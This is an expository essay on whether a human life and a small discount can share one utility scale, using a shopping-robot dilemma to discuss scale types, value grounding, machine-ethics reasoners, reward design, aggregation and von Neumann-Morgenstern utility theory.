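# Whether saving a life and getting a discount can share one utility scale

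## What a utility number says about a life and a discount

A utility function assigns a number to each possible result of a choice, with higher numbers for better results. Economists use utility functions to describe what people prefer, utilitarian philosophers use them to describe how much good an act does, and some engineers use them to program machines that compare the effects of their actions before acting. A person or program can then weight the numbers by probability, add them up and choose the option with the largest total. Whether that total means anything depends on what the numbers represent, which is especially hard to say for goods as different as a human life and a small discount.

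### The shopping agent

A shopping agent, a robot that runs errands for its owner, will save its owner 20 euros if it reaches the till before an offer ends. On the way, it comes across a stranger who has collapsed. If the agent stops to help, the stranger will live, but it will miss the offer. Otherwise, the owner will get the discount and the stranger will die.

*Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019) describes a similar case, in which a robot can either keep reanimating a person or leave to recharge its battery. The paper argues that one can construct the case so that recharging has the higher expected utility (the average of the utilities, weighted by probability), yet the robot should plausibly continue the rescue. The shopping case is plainer because only 20 euros is weighed against saving a life.

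An *outcome* is the whole result of an action, and a *consequence* is one feature of that result, such as a saved life or a discount. The agent chooses between an outcome in which the stranger lives and the agent pays full price, and one in which the stranger dies and the agent gets the discount. In other possible outcomes, a passer-by saves the stranger while the agent hurries on and gets the discount, or the agent stops to help but fails to revive the stranger and misses the discount.

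The four outcomes, from best to worst, are "both", "life only", "discount only" and "neither". This is a *value ordering*, a ranking that doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. A utility function for this ordering is any assignment of numbers that gives better outcomes higher numbers, such as 3, 2, 1 and 0, or 1,000,001, 1,000,000, 1 and 0. Both lists represent the same ranking, although a naive reading would make a life worth two discounts on the first and a million on the second.

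### Three types of scale

The standard way of sorting out such cases comes from psychology. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether human sensation could be measured, and ended in disagreement, mostly about what "measurement" meant. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that measurement comes in several forms, which differ in how far the numbers can be changed and still serve their purpose. Stevens used this test to decide which statistics suit which data. It works just as well for statements about value. Such a statement has a definite truth value only if no permitted change of the numbers would make it switch between true and false.

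An *ordinal* scale records only order, so its numbers can be transformed by any strictly increasing function. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals by hardness from 1 for the softest to 10 for the hardest, and the gaps between the numbers have no meaning. If utility is ordinal, the two lists above are the same measurement written in two ways, and it is meaningless to say that a life is worth two discounts or a million.

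An *interval* scale allows fewer comparisons. One may replace each number *u* with *au* + *b*, where *a* is above zero. For example, multiplying a Celsius temperature by 9/5 and adding 32 converts it to Fahrenheit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 140 and 86, so the ratio between them changes. Ratios between differences stay the same. A rise from 30 to 60 degrees Celsius is twice a rise from 0 to 15, and in Fahrenheit the two rises are 54 and 27 degrees.

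The second list of utilities behaves in the same way. Multiply every number in it by 5 and add 100:

| Outcome | Utility | Same utility, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 100 |
| Discount only | 1 | 105 |
| Life only | 1,000,000 | 5,000,100 |
| Both | 1,000,001 | 5,000,105 |

The change reduces the ratio of the "life only" number to the "discount only" number from a million to 47,620, so this ratio has no meaning on an interval scale. But the step from "neither" to "life only" is still exactly a million times the step from "neither" to "discount only".

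A *ratio* scale permits only multiplication by a positive constant, as when we multiply inches by 2.54 to get centimetres. It has a true zero, so we can say that one plank is twice as long as another. A true zero is hard to find for whole outcomes, since it would have to be an outcome with no value, good or bad.

An interval scale is enough for the shopping agent. Stevens observed that calendar dates form an interval scale, while periods of time, which are differences between dates, form a ratio scale. Saving a life and getting a discount are likewise differences between outcomes. The *exchange rate* between them, or how much of one good makes up for losing a unit of the other, compares two such differences, so an interval scale can express it. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) already treats utility this way in its act-utilitarian calculation, as a real number gained or lost when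 one state of the world changes to another.

An interval scale is easy to assume by accident. Narens (1981) notes that anyone who treats a type of scale as proper for a variable makes empirical assumptions about that variable. When people rate their agreement from 1 to 7, there is no obvious reason to think that the gap between 5 and 6 equals the gap between 6 and 7. A programmer who numbers the four outcomes 0 to 3 and has a machine average them assumes that such gaps are equal. Adding up ranks is a mistake for the same reason.

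### What makes the numbers correct

Suppose that utility does form an interval scale. One programmer sets the utility gain from saving a life at a million times the gain from a discount, and another sets it at 50,000 times. Changing the unit or zero point cannot turn one assignment into the other, so the two programmers disagree about more than the choice of scale. The scale type determines which operations are valid on each set of numbers, but not which set is correct or why. The facts, choices or moral judgements that would settle this are the *grounding* of the scale.

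Every measurement is partly convention. Stevens defined measurement as assigning numerals to things "so as to represent facts and conventions about them", and on an interval scale the unit and the zero are conventions. It therefore makes no important difference whether the worst outcome gets 0 or 100. The choice between a million and 50,000 does matter, because a machine that uses one number will take risks that a machine using the other will not.

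When someone lays two rods end to end, the combined length matches the sum of their numbers. Nobody can lay a life end to end with a row of discounts, but that doesn't prove the two can't share a scale. One member of the British committee argued that a law relating sensation to the strength of a stimulus was meaningless until addition had a meaning for sensations. Stevens disagreed. He wrote that, given three suitably built balances, one could manufacture a set of standard weights without ever placing two of them in the same pan. A scale for lives and discounts would likewise need to be based on some operation other than physical addition.

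An agent's designer could put a life and a discount on one utility scale in several ways. The designer could ask what chance of saving the life would be exactly as good as a guaranteed discount, study what people pay or accept for small changes in their own risk of death, or make a moral judgement directly and write it down. Each method might yield a well-behaved interval scale, but the scales might differ, and the designer could not then choose between them on mathematical grounds alone.

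Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, complains that economists use "utility" both for a person's good or wellbeing and for the value of a function that represents the person's preferences. If an owner would rather have the 20 euros than have a stranger live, the discount correctly gets the higher number in a function that represents the owner's preferences. That doesn't make the discount better. The shopping agent's numbers have to follow what is better, whatever the owner wants.

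Decision theory, in its usual form, does not supply the missing standard either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the normative theory as a minimal account of rationality, which covers how a person's preferences and beliefs fit together but not which desires are appropriate. The callous owner can count as rational on this account if those callous preferences are consistent.

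Builders of ethical machines have met both problems. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of such systems, lists two difficulties for consequentialist designs, "aggregation problems" and "determining utility". Determining utility is the grounding problem. Aggregation involves more than scale types, but a machine cannot sensibly add utilities until it is clear that their scale allows addition.

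### How the two goods differ

The life and the discount differ in three ways at once, and arguments about them often slide from one to another.

Survival is an enormously larger benefit than 20 euros off a purchase, but a difference in size alone does not keep two things off a common scale. Discounts of 20 euros and 20,000 euros are both sums of money, just as a millimetre and a light year are both lengths.

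Saving a life and getting a discount also differ in kind. Money is useful for what it buys, while being alive is a condition of enjoying anything that money buys. In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) use an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson to illustrate the difficulty of comparing different kinds of goods. An agent may take an apple, or toss a coin and win a holiday in Hawaii if it lands heads. The holiday is clearly worth more than the apple, but how much more is uncertain, and an offer of 100, 1,000 or 1,001 apples is not necessarily any more attractive. Kolker and colleagues conclude that apples and holidays are not proportionally comparable.

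Apples and a holiday can share one utility scale if the utility of apples levels off as their number grows. A person can eat only so many, so the thousandth apple can add almost nothing. The example therefore counts only against the assumption that 1,000 apples are worth 1,000 times as much as one. This reply is weaker for money, because the owner can save it, spend it on almost anything, or give it away.

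The third difference is who benefits. The 20-euro discount benefits the owner, and the rescue benefits a stranger. Philosophers distinguish what is good *for* a person, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* connects with welfare, from what is good *simpliciter*, as when someone says it is good that somebody came. To put both outcomes on one scale, the agent must either compare what is good for the owner with what is good for the stranger, or judge how good each outcome is from no particular person's standpoint. The comparison is further complicated because the agent is shopping on the owner's behalf.

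The life and the discount differ in size, kind and recipient, and changing the case separates these differences. If the owner is the one who collapses, both goods go to the same person and differ only in size and kind. If the choice is between 20 euros off for the owner and 20 euros off for a stranger, only the recipient differs. If an objection to the common scale still has force in the first variant, it cannot depend on whose good is at stake.

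### The claim at issue

Almost everyone agrees that the stranger's life matters more than the discount and that the shopping agent should stop. They disagree about what this ranking implies for the utility numbers, for risks and for large quantities.

Two agents can rank the outcomes identically and still choose differently under risk. Suppose an agent can stop to help, which saves the life with probability *p*, or go on and get the discount for certain. If it maximises expected utility, it stops when *p* times the utility gain from "neither" to "life only" exceeds the gain from "neither" to "discount only". With utilities of 0 for "neither", 1 for "discount only" and 2 for "life only", it stops only if *p* is above one half. If "life only" has a utility of 1,000,000 instead, it stops whenever *p* is above one in a million.

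Even on an interval scale, the four utilities above give only the size of one discount relative to one life. They are not enough to compare a life with a loss of 20 euros for each of a million shoppers. That comparison also requires assuming that benefits to different people add up, a moral assumption that many people reject when a life is weighed against those benefits.

The claim to be tested is that no single numerical scale can include both saving a life and getting a discount. Kolker and colleagues come close to this claim when they write that "There is no method of assigning relative utilities to all possible states." As a claim about ordinal scales, it is false for the four outcomes, which can be ranked 0, 1, 2 and 3. It could be true of ordinal scales only if some outcomes were *incomparable*, meaning that neither was better and they were not equally good. Hardly anyone thinks that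 one life and one discount are incomparable.

The serious version of the problem concerns interval scales, which represent how much better one option is than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reports that some authors call two goods incommensurable when one can rank them but can't say how much better one is. For example, a person might clearly prefer oatmeal to cereal for breakfast but be unable to say by how much. Other authors use the word only when even a ranking is impossible. In the first sense, a life and a discount could be incommensurable even though everybody knows which is better.

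The interval scale might fail here in two ways. There may be no fact about how many times more a life is worth than a discount, or no finite number may be large enough. Kolker and colleagues build the second possibility into their program by sorting utilities into classes, so that any positive utility in a higher class exceeds every utility in the classes below it. If the life is in a higher class than the discount, no number of discounts would outweigh it. Under the first possibility, the designer so far has only the ranking to go on when the rescue might fail or the discounts number in the millions.

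## How formal ethical reasoners assign values, and what goes wrong when they are added

The utilities 2, 1 and 0 represent the ranking "life, discount, nothing" as well as 1,000,000, 1 and 0 do. An agent that only compares one certain rescue with one discount will behave the same way with either list. The two lists can lead to different choices once the agent adds or averages utilities.

### Opposite verdicts from one ranking

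Suppose that saving the stranger would cost three shoppers a discount each. On the low scoring, the discounts add up to 3 and the life is worth 2, so the agent doesn't save the stranger. On the high scoring, the life is worth 999,997 more than the discounts, so the agent does.

Risk has the same effect, as the earlier thresholds of one half and one in a million showed. An agent with the low scoring would abandon a stranger with a 40 percent chance of recovery, while an agent with the high scoring would stop to help.

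Other numbers would cause the same problem. If "nothing" has utility 0 and a discount has utility 1, the ranking requires only that the utility of the life, *k*, is greater than 1. If helping succeeds with probability *q*, and *n* discounts are at stake whose values add up, the agent helps when *qk* is greater than *n*, or *k* is greater than *n*/*q*. This threshold is above 1 unless helping is certain to succeed and only one discount is at stake. A programmer can therefore choose a *k* on either side of the threshold, and so produce either verdict, without violating the ranking.

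A ranking is enough to settle some risky choices. If helping had a 60 percent chance of saving the life and hurrying on had a 60 percent chance of getting the discount, helping would be better for every permitted *k*. But the odds are rarely equal in real choices, and the shopping agent's discount is close to certain while the rescue is not.

### Where working systems get their values

Researchers in machine ethics try to build explicit moral reasoning into machines. In the late 2010s they produced several formal reasoners, which differ in what the designer has to supply.

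Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, presented a software library for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents". HERA can judge one situation by several principles, including utilitarianism and the doctrine of double effect, which covers actions that have both good and bad effects. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) added a Kantian principle to the library. It explains that the user first writes a causal agency model of the situation, and the program then checks whether logical formulae hold in that model. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) raises the concern that a human has to build these models in advance, since the agent cannot change them when circumstances change.

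The utilities are part of what someone has to write down. Dennis (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, sets out the double-effect model in Juno, a later re-implementation of HERA. The model contains a utility function, and an action has to meet five conditions:

- The action's own utility is at least zero.
- The utility of everything the agent intends is at least zero.
- At least one intended consequence has a utility above zero.
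- No bad consequence is the means to a good one.
- The overall utility is positive.

Only the last condition depends on how large the utilities are. The others depend on whether something is good or bad and on what causes what.

Suppose the shopping agent hurries past the stranger to secure three discounts. Hurrying is neutral in itself, the agent intends only the discounts, and the stranger's death does not help bring them about, so the first four conditions allow it. If the model counts the death as a consequence of hurrying, the low scoring gives a total utility of 3 − 2 = 1, and the doctrine permits leaving the stranger to die, while the high scoring gives −999,997, and the doctrine forbids it. People often cite double effect as an alternative to adding up consequences, but its verdict here depends on the scores assigned, as utilitarianism's does. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* describes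 another system that uses deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, but still includes a utility function in each of its formal frames.

In *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017) wanted to move the burden of moral reasoning from the programmer to the program. They objected that other systems embed moral information too readily, which gives the agent ready-made answers. They wrote their framework in answer set programming, where the user states rules and a solver finds the sets of conclusions that fit them. Limarga, Song and colleagues (2024) report in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics* that the framework encodes five consequentialist principles, including act utilitarianism and a comparison of benefits with costs, and that these generally produce different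 results.

Such a program can do much of the reasoning, such as working out that the stranger will die if the agent hurries on. But to compare benefits with costs, it also needs weights for the life and the discount. It can't derive these from cause and effect, so the programmer has to assign them.

#### Preferences without numbers

Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, tried to avoid numerical weights. Their model describes a situation as a list of facts, sorts them into positive and negative, and records which are preferable to which. They rejected a purely numerical approach to dilemmas that set human lives against strategic goods, arguing that although one can count the people and price the goods, the two are hardly comparable.

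Bonnemains and colleagues test their model on the case of a military drone on its way to destroy a missile launcher that threatens an ammunition factory. The launcher fires at a supply shed close to civilians. The drone can either fly into the missile's path, which would save the civilians but destroy the drone, or continue its mission. The utilitarian part of the model gives no verdict until the researchers sort the facts into two "fields", humans and goods, and rank humans higher. The model then marks sacrificing the drone as acceptable and continuing the mission as unacceptable.

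Each decision affects several facts, so the model also needs a way to derive preferences between sets of facts from preferences between single facts. Bonnemains and colleagues offer two rules for deciding whether set *F* is preferable to set *G*. "One for each" requires that for every fact in *G*, some fact in *F* is preferable to it. "Each for one" requires that every fact in *F* is preferable to some fact in *G*.

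Neither rule depends on how many facts a set contains. If *F* contains one life and *G* contains a million separate discounts, both rules rank *F* higher, because the life is preferable to each discount taken singly. The designer entered only a preference for one life over one discount, but the rules imply the much stronger claim that no number of discounts outweighs a life. Similarly, if the survival of five people enters the model as five facts, each exactly as good as the survival of one other person, neither rule ranks saving the five above saving the one. Bonnemains and colleagues avoid this in their trolley example by treating "five people are alive" as a single fact and ranking it by hand above one person's survival.

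They admit that ranking the fields could lead to questionable conclusions, because a fact in the higher field always outweighs any fact in the lower one, whatever their magnitudes. Under this strict priority, if the human field included minor injuries, the shopping agent would give up any amount of its owner's money to spare a stranger a bruise. The model also treats the effects of every decision as certain, so it cannot handle a rescue that might fail.

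#### Degrees of duty

A value-driven agent chooses its actions by how far they satisfy or violate a set of duties. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes a robot that looks after an elderly person. It has seven duties, including minimising harm to the patient, doing the patient good and respecting the patient's autonomy. Each action gets a whole-number score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to 2 for a high degree of satisfaction.

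In one of their situations, the robot has a full battery and has already reminded the patient to take medication, but the patient has refused. The table below lists the robot's six possible actions, the sum of each action's seven numbers, and the robot's actual ranking of the actions.

| Action | Sum of duty degrees | Robot's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the patient that it will notify an overseer | −1 | 1 |
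| Notify the overseer | −2 | 2 |
| Go back to waiting for tasks | −1 | 3 |
| Charge its battery | −1 | 4 |
| Engage the patient | −3 | 5 |
| Remind the patient | −4 | 6 |

Simply adding the duty scores would leave three actions tied for first place and rank notifying the overseer below them. The robot instead uses a method based on ethicists' judgements about which of two actions is better, in cases where the ethicists agree. A learning program searches for minimum differences between duty scores that reproduce all of these judgements.

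One learned clause makes an action preferable to another if it is at least one degree better at avoiding harm to the patient. The action may be up to two degrees worse at doing the patient good and up to one degree worse at honouring commitments, but it must be no worse at preventing long periods of immobility. The clause sets no limit on the loss of autonomy. It ranks notifying the overseer above waiting for tasks, even though notifying has the lower total.

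This method has a clearer grounding than numbers a programmer picks alone, because the principle has to match judgements that ethicists share. Liao and colleagues point out that the learned principle fits all its training cases. It could still be wrong about new ones, and a robot trained on care for the elderly has learned nothing about discounts. Training the shopping agent this way would require ethicists to agree on, for example, whether a 1 percent chance of saving a life outweighs 500 discounts. Everyone agrees that one life outweighs one discount, but that judgement shows only that *k* is above 1.

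Researchers have since revised these designs, but the designs still need such input. Liao and colleagues used assumption-based argumentation, a formal method for working out which arguments survive attack from other arguments, to explain the robot's choices. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) extends that method by assigning weights to arguments and deriving the strength of each attack from those weights. This lets a program represent one moral consideration as stronger than another, but someone still has to decide how much stronger it is.

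### Injured people and a damaged building

Limarga and colleagues give a small example in which the verdict changes with the scoring. A fire starts on the top floor of a building full of employees. A robot can evacuate them, extinguish the fire and call the fire department, in various orders. The employees will be injured unless the robot evacuates them immediately, and the damage to the building grows as long as the fire burns.

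The utilitarian principle in their system permits every plan that leads to the highest "goodness", a number that the designer attaches to the state of the world at the end of the plan. They try three ways of setting it:

| What the designer scores | Plans that the principle permits |
|---|---|
| Employees' safety only | evacuate; evacuate, call; evacuate, call, extinguish; evacuate, extinguish; evacuate, extinguish, call |
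| Safety and damage, in one total | evacuate, extinguish; evacuate, extinguish, call; extinguish, evacuate; extinguish, evacuate, call |
| Safety first, then damage | evacuate, extinguish; evacuate, extinguish, call |

When only safety counts, the robot must start with the evacuation but may then let the building burn. Adding damage to the score rules out plans that leave the fire burning longer than necessary, but it also allows plans in which the robot fights the fire first while employees are injured.

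The principle permits both "evacuate, extinguish" and "extinguish, evacuate". Since it permits only plans with the highest score, the two must have the same score, and the penalty for the injuries must equal the benefit of putting the fire out one step earlier. A slightly larger penalty would leave only the plans that evacuate first, and a slightly smaller one would leave only the plans that extinguish first. Limarga and colleagues do not argue for this balance. They say that comparing injured people with burning buildings is "not straightforward", and they ask when it would be acceptable to let someone get injured to avoid severe structural damage.

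Applying safety first and using damage only to choose among the remaining plans gives the sensible result here, without anyone having to say how many square metres of damaged office are worth a broken arm.

Limarga and colleagues also try principles that use no goodness scores. The designer classes each condition as harmful or not, with no degrees in between. The principle of harm avoidance then excludes any plan that ends in a harmful condition, unless every available plan does. If both injuries and damage are classed as harmful, no plan passes, because evacuating first leaves extra damage and extinguishing first leaves injured people. A shopping agent would get stuck in the same way if its designer listed both the stranger's death and the missed discount as harms. Removing the missed discount from the list solves the problem, but only because the designer has then decided in advance that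 a discount doesn't count against a life.

The paper's main result is a proof of which of 15 formal properties each principle satisfies. Utilitarianism satisfies ten, including that no available plan has a higher goodness than a permitted one. The proofs hold for any goodness function. A utilitarian robot that valued furniture above people would satisfy the same ten properties, so these properties test the principle but not the goodness values.

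### Rewards from scientific models

The same difficulty affects machines that learn by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to favour the actions that bring the most reward, so designers express their values through the size of the rewards. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, report that published reward functions for autonomous vehicles assign a collision anything from −10 to −1,000. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* raises a similar problem with a robot whose designers gave large negative utilities to violations of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. This hand-coding made the robot's ethics "extremely fragile", and the designers could find out whether the numbers worked only by running expensive experiments.

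Rigley and colleagues proposed taking the values from mathematical models that specialists already use. They tested the idea on three simulated drones. One drops aid in a disaster area, another crosses a game reserve and should not disturb the animals, and a third carries a defibrillator to someone in cardiac arrest. Each drone was tested on five different grids of 20 by 20 squares. On every grid, the researchers compared one reward function derived from a model with five set by hand, which a programmer had tuned from one attempt to the next, for a total of 90 runs.

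In the disaster case, the drone with modelled rewards relieved more total damage than the average drone with hand-set rewards on four of the five grids, and more damage per square on three. Some hand-set drones did better than the modelled one. In the game reserve, the modelled drone disturbed no wildlife on any grid, while the hand-set drones disturbed significantly more. In the defibrillator case, the modelled drone gave the patient a better expected chance of survival than the hand-set average, but only matched the best hand-set results.

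There are two reasons for caution about this comparison. A single programmer tuned all the hand-set rewards, which Rigley and colleagues acknowledge as a possible source of bias. They also judged the drones largely by predicted damage, changes to wildlife dynamics and expected survival. They had used these same quantities to build the modelled rewards, so drones trained on those rewards had an advantage.

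Even if one accepts the results, they provide little information about exchange rates. In the reserve and in the defibrillator case, only one good was at stake, and the model estimated how much of it each move would gain or lose. This is a factual question, and a model of animal populations or cardiac arrest can give a better estimate than a programmer's guess. The disaster case had three separate quantities: lives lost, lives affected and the cost of the damage. Published equations predicted each from an area's economic output, size and population, but gave no way to combine them. Rigley and colleagues assumed that the three were equally important and multiplied them together.

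Multiplying deaths by damage fixes an exchange rate between lives and money. If the equations predict *L* deaths and damage costing *D*, one more death raises the product by as much as *D*/*L* in extra damage. With 10 predicted deaths and damage of 20,000 units, a life counts for 2,000 units. With 1,000 predicted deaths and the same damage, it counts for 20. This is a strange rate, because each life counts for less against property when more people are expected to die. No disaster expert supplied it, and it follows entirely from the decision to multiply.

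The designers also set some values by hand. Every modelled reward function includes 50 points for reaching the destination, whether the model's output is a survival rate below 1 or a product of deaths, people affected and costs. In two of the cases, the researchers also subtracted a constant from the modelled values so that the drone would not keep circling valuable squares. Because the drone collects a reward at every step, the constant counts once for each step and makes long routes less attractive, whereas subtracting a constant from every value on an interval scale for whole outcomes would not affect any choice.

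Rigley and colleagues say that their method replaces only the error-prone numbers people use to translate moral principles, not moral philosophy itself. That is fair for the two cases with a single good. With several goods, choosing the numbers is itself a moral judgement, and the models moved that judgement from a list of rewards into a formula.

### Combining values, uncertainties and opinions

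*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) distinguishes three tasks that are all called aggregation. *Value aggregation* combines the morally relevant features of an option into an overall evaluation. *Uncertainty aggregation* combines evaluations across the ways the world might be and across the moral views that might be correct. *Social aggregation* combines the preferences or judgements of different people.

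The shopping agent needs to aggregate values even when it is certain of every fact and consults nobody. Baum and Slavkovik propose four minimal conditions for aggregation. A single value should stay as it is, adding something neutral should change nothing, adding something good should raise the total, and improving one item should never lower the total. Ordinary addition meets all four, and so does a rule for goods that counts the most valuable item in full, the next at half its value, the next at a quarter, and so on. If a life is scored at 2 and a discount at 1, three discounts are worth 3 by addition but 1.75 by the halving rule, which keeps the total for any number of discounts below 2. These scores therefore favour three discounts over a life only if we also assume that values add up.

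When an agent is unsure which moral view is right, its decision also depends on a hidden choice of units for each view's scores. Baum and Slavkovik's formula multiplies the value that each moral view gives an option in each possible situation by the probability of that combination, and adds up the results. If an agent gives the low and high scorings equal probability, the average value of a life is 500,001 and that of a discount is 1, so the agent helps if the chance of success is above about two in a million. But on an interval scale, the agent's designer may divide every number in the high scoring by a million without changing its meaning. The averages then become 1.5 for a life and about 0.5 for a discount, and the agent helps only if the chance of success is above one in three. Averaging across moral views requires a common unit, and neither scoring provides one.

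If philosophers can't agree on how many discounts equal a life, designers could ask the public and combine the answers. Much current work on AI alignment takes this approach, called social aggregation, for example by training systems on human feedback. Baum and Slavkovik argue that this only moves the moral problem, because designers still have to decide who counts as a stakeholder, how to measure people's views and which procedure should combine them. No procedure can have every desirable property, since Kenneth Arrow proved that some modest-looking requirements for combining rankings conflict.

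Baum and Slavkovik would allow polling, but they want designers to treat it as a moral decision and state its assumptions openly so that others can challenge them. Defenders of polling could add that people who will never agree about the value of a life might still agree on a fair vote. This is a good reason to accept a poll's result as legitimate, but a weaker reason to think the result is correct, and it doesn't settle which questions to include.

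Even a unanimous poll doesn't solve the agent's problem if it asks only for rankings. A thousand people may all put a life above a discount and a discount above nothing, and *k* can still be any number greater than 1. Asking for numbers provides more information, but each respondent then has to aggregate the values privately, and the pollster has to combine the answers. Suppose two people equate a life with 10,000 discounts and a third equates it with 10 million. The median is 10,000 and the mean is 3.34 million. An agent that uses the median will help the stranger only if the chance of success is above one in 10,000, while an agent that uses the mean will help if the chance is above one in 3.34 million.

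## Building a common scale from gambles

Asking people how many discounts equal a life assumes that the values of discounts can be added together. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to construct an interval scale without that assumption. Their method starts from judgements about which gambles are better than others, and it works only if those judgements meet four conditions.

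### The axioms and the theorem

A *lottery* is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. The expression αA + (1 − α)B stands for a lottery that leads to A with probability α and to B otherwise, where A and B can be outcomes or further lotteries. A ≽ B means that A is at least as good as B, and A ~ B that they are equally good. In this notation, which differs slightly from that of Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, the four axioms are:

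- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. One can always compare them.
- *Transitivity*: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- *Independence*: for any α from 0 up to but not including 1, αC + (1 − α)A ≽ αC + (1 − α)B exactly when A ≽ B. If two gambles share a branch, that branch makes no difference to which is better.
- *Continuity*: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then αA + (1 − α)C ~ B for some α from 0 to 1. Any middle option is exactly as good as some gamble between the better and the worse.

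An ordering of lotteries satisfies all four axioms if and only if it ranks them by the expected value of some utility function *u*. This function is unique up to replacing *u* with *au* + *b*, where *a* is positive, so the utilities form an interval scale.

The utility function assigns 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. By continuity, every other outcome is exactly as good as some gamble between those two, and its utility is the gamble's chance of the best outcome. Independence then allows us to replace each outcome in a complicated lottery with its matching gamble. This leaves a single overall chance of the best outcome, which is the lottery's expected utility. Of two lotteries, the one with the larger chance is better.

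Continuity is the most controversial axiom when lives are at stake, but some people would also give up transitivity. Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, describes a runaway trolley whose driver can cause one death, a million broken legs or ten billion mild headaches. Suppose one death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than one death. Whichever the driver chooses, another would have been better. Norcross thinks transitivity is far too plausible to give up to keep the belief that a death is worse than any number of headaches.

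### The standard gamble

To put the life and the discount on one scale, take the outcomes "life only", "discount only" and "neither", and fix the unit and zero point by setting the first at 1 and the last at 0. Then compare a guaranteed discount with a rescue attempt that gives up the discount and saves the life with probability *p*. If *p* is 1, the attempt is better, and if *p* is 0, the discount is better. Continuity guarantees a value of *p* at which they are equally good. At that value,

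u(discount only) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

Decision analysts call this procedure the *standard gamble*. If a guaranteed discount is as good as a one-in-a-million chance of saving a life, the discount has a utility of 0.000001. Multiplying the three utilities by a million gives 1,000,000, 1 and 0, the high scoring used earlier. The low scoring of 2, 1 and 0 is correct only if a guaranteed discount is as good as an even chance of saving a life, which hardly anyone believes.

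The procedure can also reveal inconsistent judgements. Suppose the designer thinks saving a stranger's leg is as good as an even chance of saving a life, so saving the leg has a utility of 0.5. A two-in-a-million chance of saving the leg must then be as good as the discount, because 0.000002 × 0.5 = 0.000001, the discount's utility. If that seems wrong to the designer, they have to change at least one of their judgements.

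The theorem does not determine *p*. A designer who sets *p* at one in 50,000 can be just as consistent, so the judgement about risk has to come from outside the theorem.

### From one discount to a million

A million discounts need not equal a life in utility, even if one discount has a utility of 0.000001 and a life has a utility of 1. The theorem gives utilities to whole outcomes, and getting a million discounts is a separate outcome whose utility must be found with its own gamble. Expected utility adds across a gamble's possible outcomes, only one of which will happen. This is different from adding the values of consequences that happen together.

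Suppose the utility of *n* discounts is *n*/(*n* + 999,999). One discount still has a utility of 0.000001. A million discounts have a utility of about 0.5, so they are as good as an even chance of saving the life. No number of discounts reaches 1, the utility of saving the life for certain. An agent with these utilities can satisfy all four axioms. It will value one discount as much as a one-in-a-million chance of a rescue, but it will never give up a certain rescue for any number of discounts.

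To get from one discount to a million by multiplication, we need a further condition called *additive independence*. It requires that only the probability of each consequence matters, and not which consequences occur together. One can test this with two tosses of a fair coin:

| Coin toss | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss | Both | Neither |
| Second toss | Life only | Discount only |

Each toss gives an even chance of saving the life and an even chance of getting the discount. If the two tosses are equally good, then u(both) + u(neither) = u(life only) + u(discount only), so "both" must have a utility of 1.000001. The four axioms require only that "both" has a higher utility than "life only".

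Shakerinava and colleagues give a version of this condition for sequences of events. Suppose a coin toss decides between two sequences, and one extra event is added to the start of either sequence. If it never matters which sequence gets the extra event, then that event always adds the same utility, whatever follows it. (Their general condition also allows later events to count for less, but here they keep their full weight.) If every discount counts as the same event, a million discounts then have a utility of exactly 1, the same as the life.

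Additive independence fails if the owner is the person who collapses. A discount is useless to a dead owner, so, leaving aside any heirs, "discount only" is no better than "neither". The first coin toss is then better than the second, because it gives the discount only if the owner lives. With utilities of 0 for "neither" and "discount only", 1 for "life only" and 1.000001 for "both", the first toss has an expected utility of 0.5000005 and the second has 0.5.

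If the person in danger is a stranger, their survival probably makes little difference to what 20 euros are worth to the owner, so the condition is plausible for one life and one discount. It can still fail between discounts, for example if the owner prefers one discount for certain to a coin toss for two or none. Giving the discounts to a million different shoppers avoids this problem, but the designer then has to assume that a benefit to one person adds just as much when many others also benefit.

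Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, considers a related condition within a single life. If health, pollution, house size, education and food quality contributed separately to a good life, one could represent the life's value as a sum with one term for each. Greaves does not find that assumption plausible, since health, for example, may affect how much a person gets out of a large house.

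### A penny, 100 pounds and death

A textbook objection to continuity uses three outcomes, ranked from best to worst: receiving 100 pounds, receiving a penny, and dying. Continuity implies that some gamble between 100 pounds and death is exactly as good as a guaranteed penny. With a slightly smaller risk of death, the gamble would be better than the penny. At first, many people think nobody should risk their life for 100 pounds.

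The axiom doesn't specify the size of the risk, however, which could be one in a billion or one in a trillion. Someone who crosses a road to collect 100 pounds, rather than staying put and receiving a penny, accepts a small chance of being run over. Anyone who denies continuity here has to say that crossing would be a mistake even if the extra risk were tiny, as long as it was above zero.

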